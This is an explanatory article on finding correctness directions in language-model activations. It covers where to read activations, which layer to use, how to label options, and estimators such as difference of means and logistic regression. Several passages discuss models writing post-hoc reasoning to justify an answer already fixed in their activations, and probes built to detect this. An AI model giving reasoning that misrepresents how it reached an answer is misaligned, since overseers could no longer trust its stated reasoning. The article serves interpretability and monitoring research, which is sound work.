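# Correctness directions in language model activations: finding and testing a model's belief in each answer choice

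## What a correctness direction is

A correctness direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which correct and incorrect answers to a multiple-choice question separate. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) from the tokens before it, and its activations are the numbers it computes to make that prediction. If a correctness direction exists, a researcher can score each answer choice with one weighted sum of those numbers before the model starts its answer.

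Correctness directions are studied in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what neural networks compute. They matter for safety because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers would like to catch bad behaviour by reading it. The written reasoning is a poor guide if the activations had already fixed the answer and the model then wrote the reasoning to support it. Using a correctness direction to score each answer choice before the model starts writing might help developers detect this.

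### An example prompt

The table shows the prompt for a school science question with four options, split into 38 tokens numbered in order. `\n` stands for a newline.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens in order | Positions | Option label | Option text | Delimiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | `Question` `:` `Which` `gas` `do` `plants` `take` `in` `to` `make` `sugar` `?` `\n` | 1–13 | | | |
| Option A | `(` `A` `)` `oxygen` `\n` | 14–18 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
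| Option B | `(` `B` `)` `carbon` `monoxide` `\n` | 19–24 | 20 | 22–23 | 24 |
| Option C | `(` `C` `)` `carbon` `dioxide` `\n` | 25–30 | 26 | 28–29 | 30 |
| Option D | `(` `D` `)` `nitrogen` `\n` | 31–35 | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| Answer prompt | `Answer` `:` `(` | 36–38 | | | |

An option is one of the answer choices in the prompt. Its option label is the letter that stands for it (some papers say "symbol"), and its delimiter is the token that closes it, here the newline. Option C is correct, but options B and C both begin with "carbon", so you can't tell from the text whether option C is correct until position 29. This is why researchers look for a correctness signal at the end of an option.

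Real tokenisers split text a little differently. Most attach the space before a word to the word, and a full stop can fuse with the newline after it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used nearly the same layout and accepted such a fused token as the end of an option. The prompt ends with an open bracket because otherwise the model spreads its prediction over several almost identical tokens for one letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, ended their prompts for Google DeepMind's model Chinchilla with the same bracket for this reason.

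To continue this prompt with "C", a model has to identify carbon dioxide as the answer and also produce the letter that goes with it. A correctness direction concerns the first step, and a model can manage that step but fail at the second. Lieberum and colleagues tested Chinchilla on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions on which guessing earns 25%. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% when they scored it on the letter and 32% when they scored it on the text of the options. The 70-billion version got 68% on the letter and 65% on the text. The smaller model apparently had some information about which option was right but could not use it to choose the letter.

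### How information moves between positions

At every token position a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector: a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the residual stream at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing of its own and the layers of the network pass information to one another through it. The stream starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token. Each layer then takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so that after any given layer the stream is a running sum:

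h = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the current layer

Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that Wong and colleagues studied, has 28 layers. The example prompt has 38 positions, and the model produces one such vector after each layer at each position, for a total of 1,064. Anyone looking for a correctness direction has to choose among them.

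Within a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, and the causal mask restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The vector at position 18, the delimiter of option A, can therefore depend on the question and "oxygen" but not on "carbon dioxide". The vector at position 30 can depend on the question and the first three options but not on "nitrogen". Every option except the last thus gets its score without information about the options after it.

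An attention head multiplies the stream at the current position i by a matrix Q to get a query, qᵢ = Qhᵢ, and the stream at each permitted position j by another matrix K to get a key, kⱼ = Khⱼ. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ measures how well the query matches the key, and the softmax function turns these matches into positive weights that add up to one. The head also computes a value, vⱼ = Vhⱼ, at each permitted position. It takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, separately from the values, which determine what the head moves.

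The model predicts the answer letter at position 38, the last token of the prompt. Only the residual stream at that position feeds directly into the prediction, so anything the model has computed at position 30 must reach position 38 through attention to affect the answer. Suppose an early head has copied "C" from the label at position 26 to the delimiter at position 30, and some layer has added a signal there that marks the option as correct. A later head whose query at position 38 matches that signal will put most of its attention weight on position 30 and copy "C" to position 38.

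*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku contains heads that behave much like this. The prompt asked in which year World War II ended and gave three options. The heads attended from the end of the prompt to the tokens of the correct option, where a correct-answer feature was active. A feature here is one direction in a sparse dictionary, a large learned set of directions of which only a few are active on any one token.

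### From a direction to a score

A direction in the residual stream is a vector w with as many entries as the stream, scaled to length one. The projection of an activation h onto w is their dot product:

s = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

where d is the number of entries. If w is a correctness direction and h is an option's activation, taken for instance at its delimiter, then s is that option's correctness score.

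Invented numbers make this concrete. Let the stream have three entries and let w = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Option | Activation h at the delimiter | Correctness score s |
|---|---|---|
| A, oxygen | (1, 4, 0) | 0.6 |
| B, carbon monoxide | (0, −2, 1) | 0.8 |
| C, carbon dioxide | (3, 1, 2) | 3.4 |
| D, nitrogen | (−1, 5, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Option C scores highest. The second entry varies the most of the three but doesn't affect the score, because w is zero there. Real activations contain a lot of information about wording, position and topic, and the projection ignores any component orthogonal to w.

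A score of 3.4 is meaningful mainly in comparison with other scores from the same direction, and it is not a probability. Researchers often obtain w by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. Wong and colleagues used probes that compute σ(w · h + b), where b is a constant and σ maps the result to a value between zero and one. Since b is the same for every option and σ preserves order, neither affects which option in a question ranks highest. For a second set of questions, Wong and colleagues kept w fixed and scored the newlines with w · h alone.

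Why should correctness lie along a direction, rather than in a single entry of the vector? Part of the answer is that the entries have no special standing. One could rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Attention supplies another part. Split the activation at position j into its component along w and a remainder u at right angles to it, so that hⱼ = sⱼw + uⱼ. The match between query and key then becomes

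qᵢ · kⱼ = sⱼ (qᵢ · Kw) + qᵢ · Kuⱼ

When qᵢ · Kw is positive, the match at position j increases linearly with the correctness score there. This algebra leaves out a normalisation step that most models apply first. A head could therefore use the score as it stands in the stream, but an experiment is needed to tell whether a head in a given model does so.

The idea that directions can represent features is older than transformers. In earlier word embeddings, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. The modern version is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, that directions approximately encode some features, from a strong form, that they encode all or nearly all features. Only the weak form has to be true for a correctness direction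 to exist.

The term "the correctness direction" of a model is imprecise unless someone specifies where in the model the direction lies and what counts as correct. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only relative to a particular model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. For correctness, the definition of the feature matters a good deal. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which it combines numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. They used two definitions of being on the right track: that the current state can still reach the target, and that the final answer turns out correct. One of their methods found a direction for each definition by subtracting the average activation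 of the negative cases from that of the positive cases. The two directions agreed best at the attention heads, but even there their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, an angle of roughly 60 degrees.

### The claim that models record a belief in each option

The abstract of *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs…*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the most ambitious version of the claim, that "models record their belief in the correctness of each answer choice" along a correctness direction, at the choice's last few tokens and the delimiter after it. In the example prompt, these are positions 17 and 18 for option A and positions 28 to 30 for option C. The abstract also says that steering the model toward an answer, by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, leads it to write reasoning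 that supports that answer.

On this account, the model has a separate score for each of the four options before it reaches the word "Answer". *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) makes a similar claim, that probes can predict the model's final answer from activations just before the written reasoning begins. However, those probes do not give each rejected option its own score.

The workshop paper's sentence contains three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The weakest is that the signal is readable, meaning that some fixed w gives correct options higher scores than incorrect ones, including on questions not used to choose w. A good probe can establish only this claim. Wong and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that a probe may pick up a correlate or by-product of the computation instead of something the model uses.

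A stronger claim is that changing the score changes the model's answer. A signal can predict correctness yet be of little use for changing answers. In the arithmetic puzzle of Nwadike and colleagues, probes on the activations near the end of a solution predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of about 0.94, where AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn correct case scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one. Steering attention heads along the directions they had found corrected at most 5 of 256 test problems, and the settings that corrected 5 made 3 or 4 other answers wrong. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, where 29 steering configurations barely changed accuracy. A faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, since a control experiment successfully steered the model's refusals. However,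 erasing a difference-of-means direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the activations along it had some effect on the answers.

These null results are limited evidence against the workshop paper, because both studies tested whether steering makes a model more accurate. To do that, steering would have to supply a correct answer that the model had failed to find. Raising the score of a wrong option and seeing the model then choose it would be enough to show that an option's score has an effect.

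The strongest claim is that the score is a belief, meaning roughly that it represents what the model takes to be true rather than something that usually accompanies the truth. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It proposes that directions of this kind reflect the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and that they match a concept such as correctness only to the extent that the researcher's labels line up with those probabilities. On questions that a model nearly always gets right, the correct option is almost always the one the model favours, so a probe fitted on such questions cannot tell them apart.

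There is also some evidence against this. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The correct-answer feature, which they treat as a proxy for what the model "believes", was still more active on the true option in 93% of cases, so it was evidently tracking something other than the answer Haiku was about to give. But it may have been tracking the answer Haiku would have given without the harmful statement, which was always the true one on these questions. Questions that the model gets wrong without such a statement would be a better test.

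## Choosing the token and the layer to read

Before fitting a correctness direction, a researcher has to choose a token position and a layer to take activations from. The causal mask narrows the choice of position because it limits what information can reach each position. The table follows option C, carbon dioxide, through the example prompt.

| Token | Position | Information available there | Information still missing |
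|---|---|---|---|
| Option label, `C` | 26 | The question, options A and B | The text of option C |
| First word, `carbon` | 28 | The start of option C | Whether it is the monoxide or the dioxide |
| Last word, `dioxide` | 29 | All the text of option C | Whether the option ends here |
| Delimiter, `\n` | 30 | Option C, complete | Option D |
| Next option's label, `D` | 32 | Option C, complete | The text of option D |
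| Newline after the last option | 35 | All four options | The answer prompt |
| Answer prompt, `Answer` `:` `(` | 36–38 | All four options and the request for a letter | Nothing, by position 38 |

A probe at the option label can do well by elimination, even though the option's text comes after the label. Suppose the activation at each label records perfectly whether an earlier option was correct, and the correct option is equally likely to be in any of the four places. At label A, the chance that the option is correct is 1/4. If no earlier option was correct, the chance is 1/3 at B, 1/2 at C and 1 at D. If an earlier option was correct, it is zero. Used as scores, these chances give an AUC of 0.85 and a top-1 accuracy (the share of questions in which the correct option gets the highest score) of 100%. None of the scores uses the option's own text, so a good result at the labels would not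 show that the model evaluates each option there.

The last word is a better candidate, but the option might continue after it ("carbon dioxide" could become "carbon dioxide and water"), and the activation there contains a lot of information about the word itself. The delimiter after the option avoids both problems. It is the first position where the model has evidence that the option is complete, and if every option ends with the same delimiter, differences between scores cannot come from the token.

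The next option's label also comes after the complete option, but it differs from option to option, and the last option has no label after it. The newline at position 35 is both option D's delimiter and the first position with information about all four options. Wong and colleagues could read the winning option from it, so option D's score may reflect a comparison that was not possible for the other three. At the answer prompt, one activation covers all the options, so a single direction cannot give each option its own score.

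Studies of the model's own written answers read different tokens. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes any full stop at the end of the answer and reads the last remaining token. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tries the first and last tokens of the answer and the tokens just before and after it. A correctness direction from such a study may not match one fitted at the end of an option in the prompt.

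### Evidence for reading at punctuation

Reading at punctuation owes much to work on true and false statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a technique called activation patching on the model LLaMA-2-13B. They gave it two labelled examples and then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They also ran it with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations from that run. They then copied these into the run on the false statement, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each change moved the prediction from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

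Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first was over the city's name, and the second was at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The third was over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that this group stores whether the whole statement is true. They read the activations over the full stop for the rest of their study. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by word, so statements ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were true. The largest model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, had the third group for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

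Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the problem with the last word using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one true and one false. If both end in a full stop, their last tokens have the same embedding, so the AUC before the first layer is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, that AUC averaged 0.534 across six models. Dropping the full stop also made truth look more one-dimensional than it was. A full linear probe's AUC advantage over a single direction shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, because the identity of the last word lies along one direction.

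Models differ in how much information they store at punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short logic problems and zeroed selected activations. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy stayed high when they zeroed every activation except those at full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they zeroed only the activations at those marks. The same happened in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's layers. Zeroing nearly every activation is drastic, but a milder test gave a similar ranking. When they replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from another prompt, GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model often gave the other prompt's answer, at least in some layers, and Gemma hardly ever did.

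The evidence is stronger for lists of options. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept a single attention head in each of the last two. The first head moves information from an option's tokens to the newline at the end of that option. The second attends from the end of the prompt to those newlines, most strongly to the correct one. The cut-down model scored 66% on MMLU with both heads and about 25%, no better than guessing, without either of them. They then restricted the first head to attending within an option and the second to attending only to the newlines, and accuracy stayed high. The newlines therefore contained enough information to choose the letter.

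In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found attention heads that select among options in Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models. The most important one in Llama was head 24 of layer 17, which is also the second head in the study by Bick and colleagues. The feature that controls this head's attention is on the options' tokens, and Sun and colleagues measured it at the newline that ends each option. Because they found such heads in Gemma too, the negative result for Gemma on logic problems apparently does not extend to option lists.

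In earlier work on Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of the correct option, just before the newline. In an unfamiliar model, it therefore makes sense to try both that word and the newline.

### What Wong, Nouwen and Gatt saw at each position

Wong and colleagues compared labels, option text and newlines in each of two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They used the 2,365 four-option questions in the test set of ARC-Easy, a benchmark of elementary and middle-school science. They also used 100 colour-copying questions, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", with the options white, grey, black and brown. The original colour questions named real objects, such as bananas, but Wong and colleagues replaced the names with "this object" so that a model could not answer from memory.

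They first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and plotted each layer's activations along the first two. The method does not use the correctness labels, so if correct and incorrect options separate in the plot, correctness must be associated with some of the largest differences among the activations.

On the colour questions, activations for correct and incorrect options separated both at the option text and at the newline after it. At the labels, activations grouped by their place in the list. Each group also split by whether the previous option was correct, so activations at the label C differed when B was the answer. This split was clearest in the middle layers. A probe at the labels would need this kind of information to work by elimination.

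In the plots for both models, the first option's label was separated from the other labels. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model may not yet represent a place in the list at the first label, because there is no other item to compare it with. The model also has no earlier option whose correctness it could record. These plots are of labels, but option A's delimiter might be unusual for similar reasons, so it is worth checking a direction's accuracy separately for each place in the list.

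Shuffling the letters tested whether the grouping followed the letters or the order of the options. The grouping changed substantially in Qwen3-8B, where position in the list and alphabetical order seem to be entangled. In Llama, the grouping depended more on the order of the options.

Wong and colleagues point out that the correct colour is the only option that appears in each colour question, so the plots may show repetition rather than correctness. This is less of a problem for ARC-Easy, but its plots are much less clear. In 200 randomly chosen ARC-Easy questions, Wong and colleagues saw hints of a separation between correct and incorrect options, for instance at layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen.

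Even those hints are hard to interpret, because the ARC-Easy plots use the label tokens. Each label comes before its option's text, so a separation there can only come from the earlier options or from patterns in where the correct answer falls. The plots don't show whether correct and incorrect options separate at the newlines on science questions. A weak plot there would not rule out separation, since correctness can lie along a direction with little variance. Linear probes are a better test because they are trained on correctness, and they found a strong signal at the ARC-Easy newlines from the middle layers on.

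### Mixed delimiters and unequal lengths

The delimiter token can vary. Wong and colleagues list `\n`, the fused `.\n`, and `\n\n`, which occurs before a blank line. Their prompt has a blank line between the last option and "Answer", so option D can end with a different token from the other three.

Code that searches for the `\n` token will silently skip some options or pick up the wrong newline. It is safer to record the character position where each option ends and look up the token that covers it. Mixed delimiters also weaken the main argument for reading at the delimiter, since the tokens are no longer identical. Vicidomini's check at the embedding applies here too. In models such as Llama and Qwen, which add no position information to the embedding, a probe on the delimiters before the first layer should have an AUC of 0.5. A clearly higher value on held-out questions means the punctuation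 alone predicts the answer. Removing final full stops and using single newlines throughout solves most of these problems.

Options also differ in length, but reading one delimiter gives each option one activation. Combining scores from all of an option's tokens introduces bias. The average includes tokens at which the answer was still incomplete, and the maximum favours long options because they have more chances at a high score.

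*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared such methods and found that averaging lowered the AUC for truthfulness but not for sentiment, perhaps because sentiment is spread over a whole review. The comparison put averaging at some disadvantage, since the direction always came from the last token. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) instead represents a statement by the collection of all its tokens' activations.

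Length can still confound a probe that reads at the delimiter. The activation there can reflect how long the option was, so if correct options in a dataset tend to be longer, the probe can use length to identify them. Wong and colleagues did not test for length or position biases. Scoring the options by length alone would give a simple baseline.

### Choosing a layer

A probe on an early layer can score very well without tracking truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes got negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost entirely backwards, with an AUC near zero. The problem disappeared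 in the middle layers.

One explanation is that early layers represent whether two things are closely associated, as Marks and Tegmark propose for a similar pattern. A direction that tracks this association would do well on "Which of these is a gas?" and badly on "Which of these is not a gas?". Including some negated questions when choosing a layer takes little extra work and would reveal this problem.

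The best layer also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues found that directions for simple facts emerged in early to middle layers, while directions for arithmetic emerged much later. A layer chosen using science facts may therefore be too early for arithmetic.

Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose the last layer at which the activation over the full stop still had a strong effect, which was layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A more common method is to fit a direction at every layer and keep the one that scores best. Using the same questions to choose the layer and to report its accuracy inflates the result.

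The inflation can be estimated from the test set Wong and colleagues used, which was 10% of ARC-Easy, or about 236 questions. A direction with no signal would have an expected top-1 accuracy of 25% on these questions, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The best of 28 independent layers would reach about 31% by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller. Wong and colleagues avoid the issue by plotting every layer.

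Vicidomini's procedure chooses the layer using only the training folds, then accounts for the search over layers with a permutation test. The test randomly swaps the "true" and "false" labels within each pair, repeats the whole analysis, including the search, and records the best AUC. On 45 pairs of well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best AUC across 29 layers averaged 0.588 with shuffled labels, well above the 0.5 one might assume. The real labels gave 0.938, which none of the 200 shuffled runs reached, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent is to pick at random which option in each question counts as correct.

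The 29 layers here are the model's 28 plus the embedding, which Vicidomini numbers as layer 0. Bick and colleagues number the first layer after the embedding as layer 0, so "layer 16" refers to different places in the two studies.

Choosing a layer using held-out data can still give a poor result if those data don't resemble the data the probe will be used on. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B for two probes meant to detect lies. The paper instead used layers 22 and 36 for its main results. Moving one of the probes from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its AUC from 0.65 to 0.86 on one test but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.17 on another.

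Instead of choosing one layer, *HalluTracer* (2026) averages the outputs of probes at every layer to predict whether a model's answer will be truthful. In all 18 conditions tested, this beat the single layer that looked best on the training data, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. Averaging is probably better if the aim is only to predict correctness. But an average over layers does not correspond to one direction at one place in the model, so a researcher who wants to edit the score and see whether the answer changes still has to pick a layer.

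## Choosing the labels and fitting the direction

Choosing a position and a layer gives a researcher one activation for each option. To fit a correctness direction, the researcher must also choose a label for each option, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and an estimator to turn the labelled activations into a vector w.

### The true answer or the model's answer

The labels can come from the answer key or from the model's answers. Suppose a model answers the example question with "B", carbon monoxide. Option C is labelled 1 under the answer key, but option B is labelled 1 under the model's answer. The two labellings differ on B and C and match on A and D. They match on all four options for any question the model gets right.

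Most datasets therefore do little to separate the two. If a model answers 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly, the labellings differ on two options in each of the 10 questions it gets wrong, which is 20 of the 400 options, or 5%. With n options per question and accuracy a, the share is 2(1 − a)/n, so for four-option questions it is still only 20% at an accuracy of 60%.

The fitted directions will usually be similar too. The simplest estimator subtracts the mean activation of the 0s from the mean activation of the 1s. With that estimator, the choice of label changes the direction by

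w_key − w_model = (1 − a) · n/(n − 1) · (m_missed − m_picked)

where m_missed is the mean activation of the correct options that the model failed to choose, and m_picked is the mean activation of the incorrect options it chose instead. At 90% accuracy with four options, the factor in front is 0.13. Even if the model represents these two groups very differently, only 13% of the difference reaches w.

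In their notation, Wong and colleagues label an option 1 if it is correct, but they describe training the probe to predict which option the model will select. These two targets match only where the model answers correctly. Their result is best read as evidence of a signal for options that are correct and that the model usually chooses.

The answer key is the better label for catching the model's mistakes, but testing whether the model had settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning requires the model's own answer. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs…* makes a claim of this kind. The letter the model favours immediately after the prompt is the most suitable label for testing such a claim, since the model's answer may change once it has written some reasoning.

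Labels taken from the model's own answers also reflect its faults in choosing letters. The small version of Chinchilla scored 26% when answering by letter, so its letters would be nearly useless as labels. Some models favour one letter, such as "A", regardless of the option's content, and a probe fitted to their answers may learn to score the first option higher. Shuffling the options for each question reduces this problem.

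Storing both labels and including more of the questions that the model gets wrong takes little effort. If the model missed half the questions in the training set, the labellings differ on 25% of options and the factor in the formula rises from 0.13 to 0.67. These questions also help later in testing whether the score reflects the model's own judgement.

### The difference of means

In symbols, the difference of means is

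w = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the options labelled 1 and 0. There are no settings to tune, and the result is fairly stable even when the residual stream has thousands of entries.

Its weakness as a classifier is that it ignores how noisy each entry is. A corrected version divides out the noise:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here S is the within-class covariance matrix of the activations. It describes how much each activation entry varies, and how the entries vary together, among options with the same label. This method is called linear discriminant analysis and dates from the 1930s.

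An invented example in two dimensions shows the difference. Suppose the correct options have mean (2, 1) and the incorrect ones have mean (1, −1). Within each class, the two entries are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The difference of means is (1, 2). Dividing each entry by its variance gives the corrected direction, (1/1, 2/4) = (1, 0.5). The table lists the scores of four options along each direction. Neither direction has length one, but rescaling them to length one would not change the order of the scores.

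| Option | Activation | Score with (1, 2) | Score with (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, oxygen | (1, −2) | −3 | 0 |
| B, carbon monoxide | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| C, carbon dioxide | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D, nitrogen | (1.5, −1) | −0.5 | 1 |

The difference of means ranks option B first because B has a high value in the noisy second entry. The corrected direction gives that entry a quarter of the weight and ranks option C first. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, the AUC is 0.80 for the difference of means and 0.84 for the corrected direction, the highest AUC any direction can reach here.

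The correction is harder in a real model. With 4,096 entries per activation, which is typical of a 7-billion-parameter model, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries. It has no inverse if there are fewer options than entries in the activation. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of S makes it invertible, but the constant has to be tuned.

Marks and Tegmark argue that the uncorrected difference can be better for finding the direction along which the model represents truth. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. An estimator built for classification tilts w to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. The tilted w separates true from false statements better on that dataset, but it no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means still points along it, provided the unrelated feature is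 equally common among true and false statements.

They tested this by adding directions to a model's activations on false statements about Spanish translations. An effect of 0 meant that the model's answer did not change, and an effect of 1 meant that it called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with both methods fitted on statements about cities, the difference of means had an effect of 0.77 and logistic regression had an effect of 0.13, although the two kinds of probe had classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.55.

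Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the size of the change. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's output from its value at the average false statement to its value at the average true one. As a result, the change along a direction at an angle α to the difference of means is cos α times as long as the change along the difference of means itself. In the example above, α is 37 degrees, so the change along the corrected direction is 20% shorter. Angles can be much larger in thousands of dimensions, so comparing changes of equal length would be fairer.

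### Logistic regression

Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is 1 for options labelled 1 and −1 for the others. The sum is small when the probe gives most options the right label with confidence. The first term, called an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, and it matters more when C is small. Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand options can fit its training data perfectly by using accidental patterns.

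Wong and colleagues trained one such probe per layer on 90% of their ARC-Easy questions, or about 8,500 options. They used scikit-learn's liblinear solver with at most 5,000 iterations. To choose C, they compared seven values from 0.0001 to 3 by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the questions into ten parts and tested a probe on each part after training it on the other nine. They kept all the options of a question in the same part because those options are not independent. The results they plot use C = 0.0001, the smallest value they tried, so an even stronger penalty might have worked better.

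The size of C also affects the direction of w. As C approaches zero, w shrinks and the probe's output becomes nearly the same for every option. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero then gives a w proportional to μ₁ − μ₀, so a heavily penalised logistic regression finds nearly the same direction as the difference of means. At the other extreme, Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression gives the covariance-corrected direction. In the two-dimensional example, raising C would turn w from the direction of (1, 2) towards that of (1, 0.5). How close a given C brings w to either of these directions depends on the scale of the activations.

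The liblinear solver penalises b as well as w, which at small C can add to w a component along the overall mean activation. Subtracting that mean from all the activations before fitting avoids this.

Logistic regression is a good default for ranking options in questions like those it was trained on. If the next step is to edit activations, the difference of means is worth fitting too, to compare the effects of editing along each direction.

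### Subtracting the question's mean activation

Activations at the ends of a question's options have a lot in common, such as the topic and difficulty of the question. Centring within the question removes this shared part. For a question with n options, the centred activation of option k is

h̃ₖ = hₖ − (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n

Suppose the correct option's activation contains a vector v that the other three lack. After centring, the correct option has ¾v and each of the others has −¼v, so the correct option still differs from each of the others by v.

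Whether centring changes w depends on the estimator. If every question has one correct option and the same number of incorrect ones, centring leaves the difference of means unchanged, because each question's mean contributes equally to μ₁ and μ₀ and cancels. Centring does remove variation between questions from the covariance matrix, which changes the corrected direction and the logistic regression.

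Centring matters more when the proportion of correct answers varies between questions. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for a correctness direction in models that write computer code, using several attempts at each programming problem. Suppose an easy problem has four passing attempts and one failure, and a hard one has one pass and four failures. Suppose also that one entry of the activation depends only on the problem's topic, and is 10 for every attempt at the easy problem and 0 for every attempt at the hard one. The mean of that entry is 8 over the passes and 2 over the failures, so the difference of means gives it a weight of 6, even though it can't distinguish passes from failures on the same problem. Centring within each problem reduces that weight to zero. In their follow-up experiments, Miglani and colleagues centred the activations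 this way, using only problems with at least one pass and one failure.

Centring causes a problem for analyses of timing. The mean includes option D, so the centred activation of option A contains information that was not available at option A's delimiter. Centring only to fit w, then scoring the original activations, avoids this. The ranking of options within a question is the same either way.

Activations may also differ with an answer choice's place in the list. Subtracting the average activation for each place removes this difference, which subtracting the question's mean does not. This helps most when the correct answers are unevenly spread over the four places.

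### Ranking pairs of options

Another way to remove what the options share is to fit the probe to differences between them. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared two candidate answers to the same question with the score

s(A, B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

The formula has no constant b, so swapping the candidates reverses the sign of the score but doesn't change which candidate wins. Without this property, a probe can learn to prefer whichever candidate comes first. Kirin's earlier probe had this problem. It was trained on pairs in random order, but the better candidate always came first in the test, which inflated the results.

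Kirin's candidates were complete answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, but the method carries over to options in a prompt. A four-option question gives three pairs, each with the correct option and one incorrect option, and w minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−w · (h_correct − h_incorrect))) plus a penalty. Since w · (h_A − h_B) equals w · h_A − w · h_B, the result is still a single direction that gives each option its own score. A close relative treats all four options at once and models the probability that option k is correct as

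exp(w · hₖ) / (exp(w · h₁) + … + exp(w · h₄))

Unlike Wong and colleagues' probe, both versions are trained using the fact that each question has exactly one correct option. They are a natural choice for picking the best option within a question. Shuffling is still necessary, because an option's activation can reflect its place in the list.

### Fitting without correctness labels

Principal component analysis sets w to the unit vector that maximises the sum of (w · h̃)² over all centred activations. In the two-dimensional example, if a quarter of the options are correct, the first component points roughly along (0.1, 1). Projections onto it are nearly all noise from the second entry, so the AUC falls to 0.77. In a real model, the largest differences between options may reflect their wording rather than their correctness.

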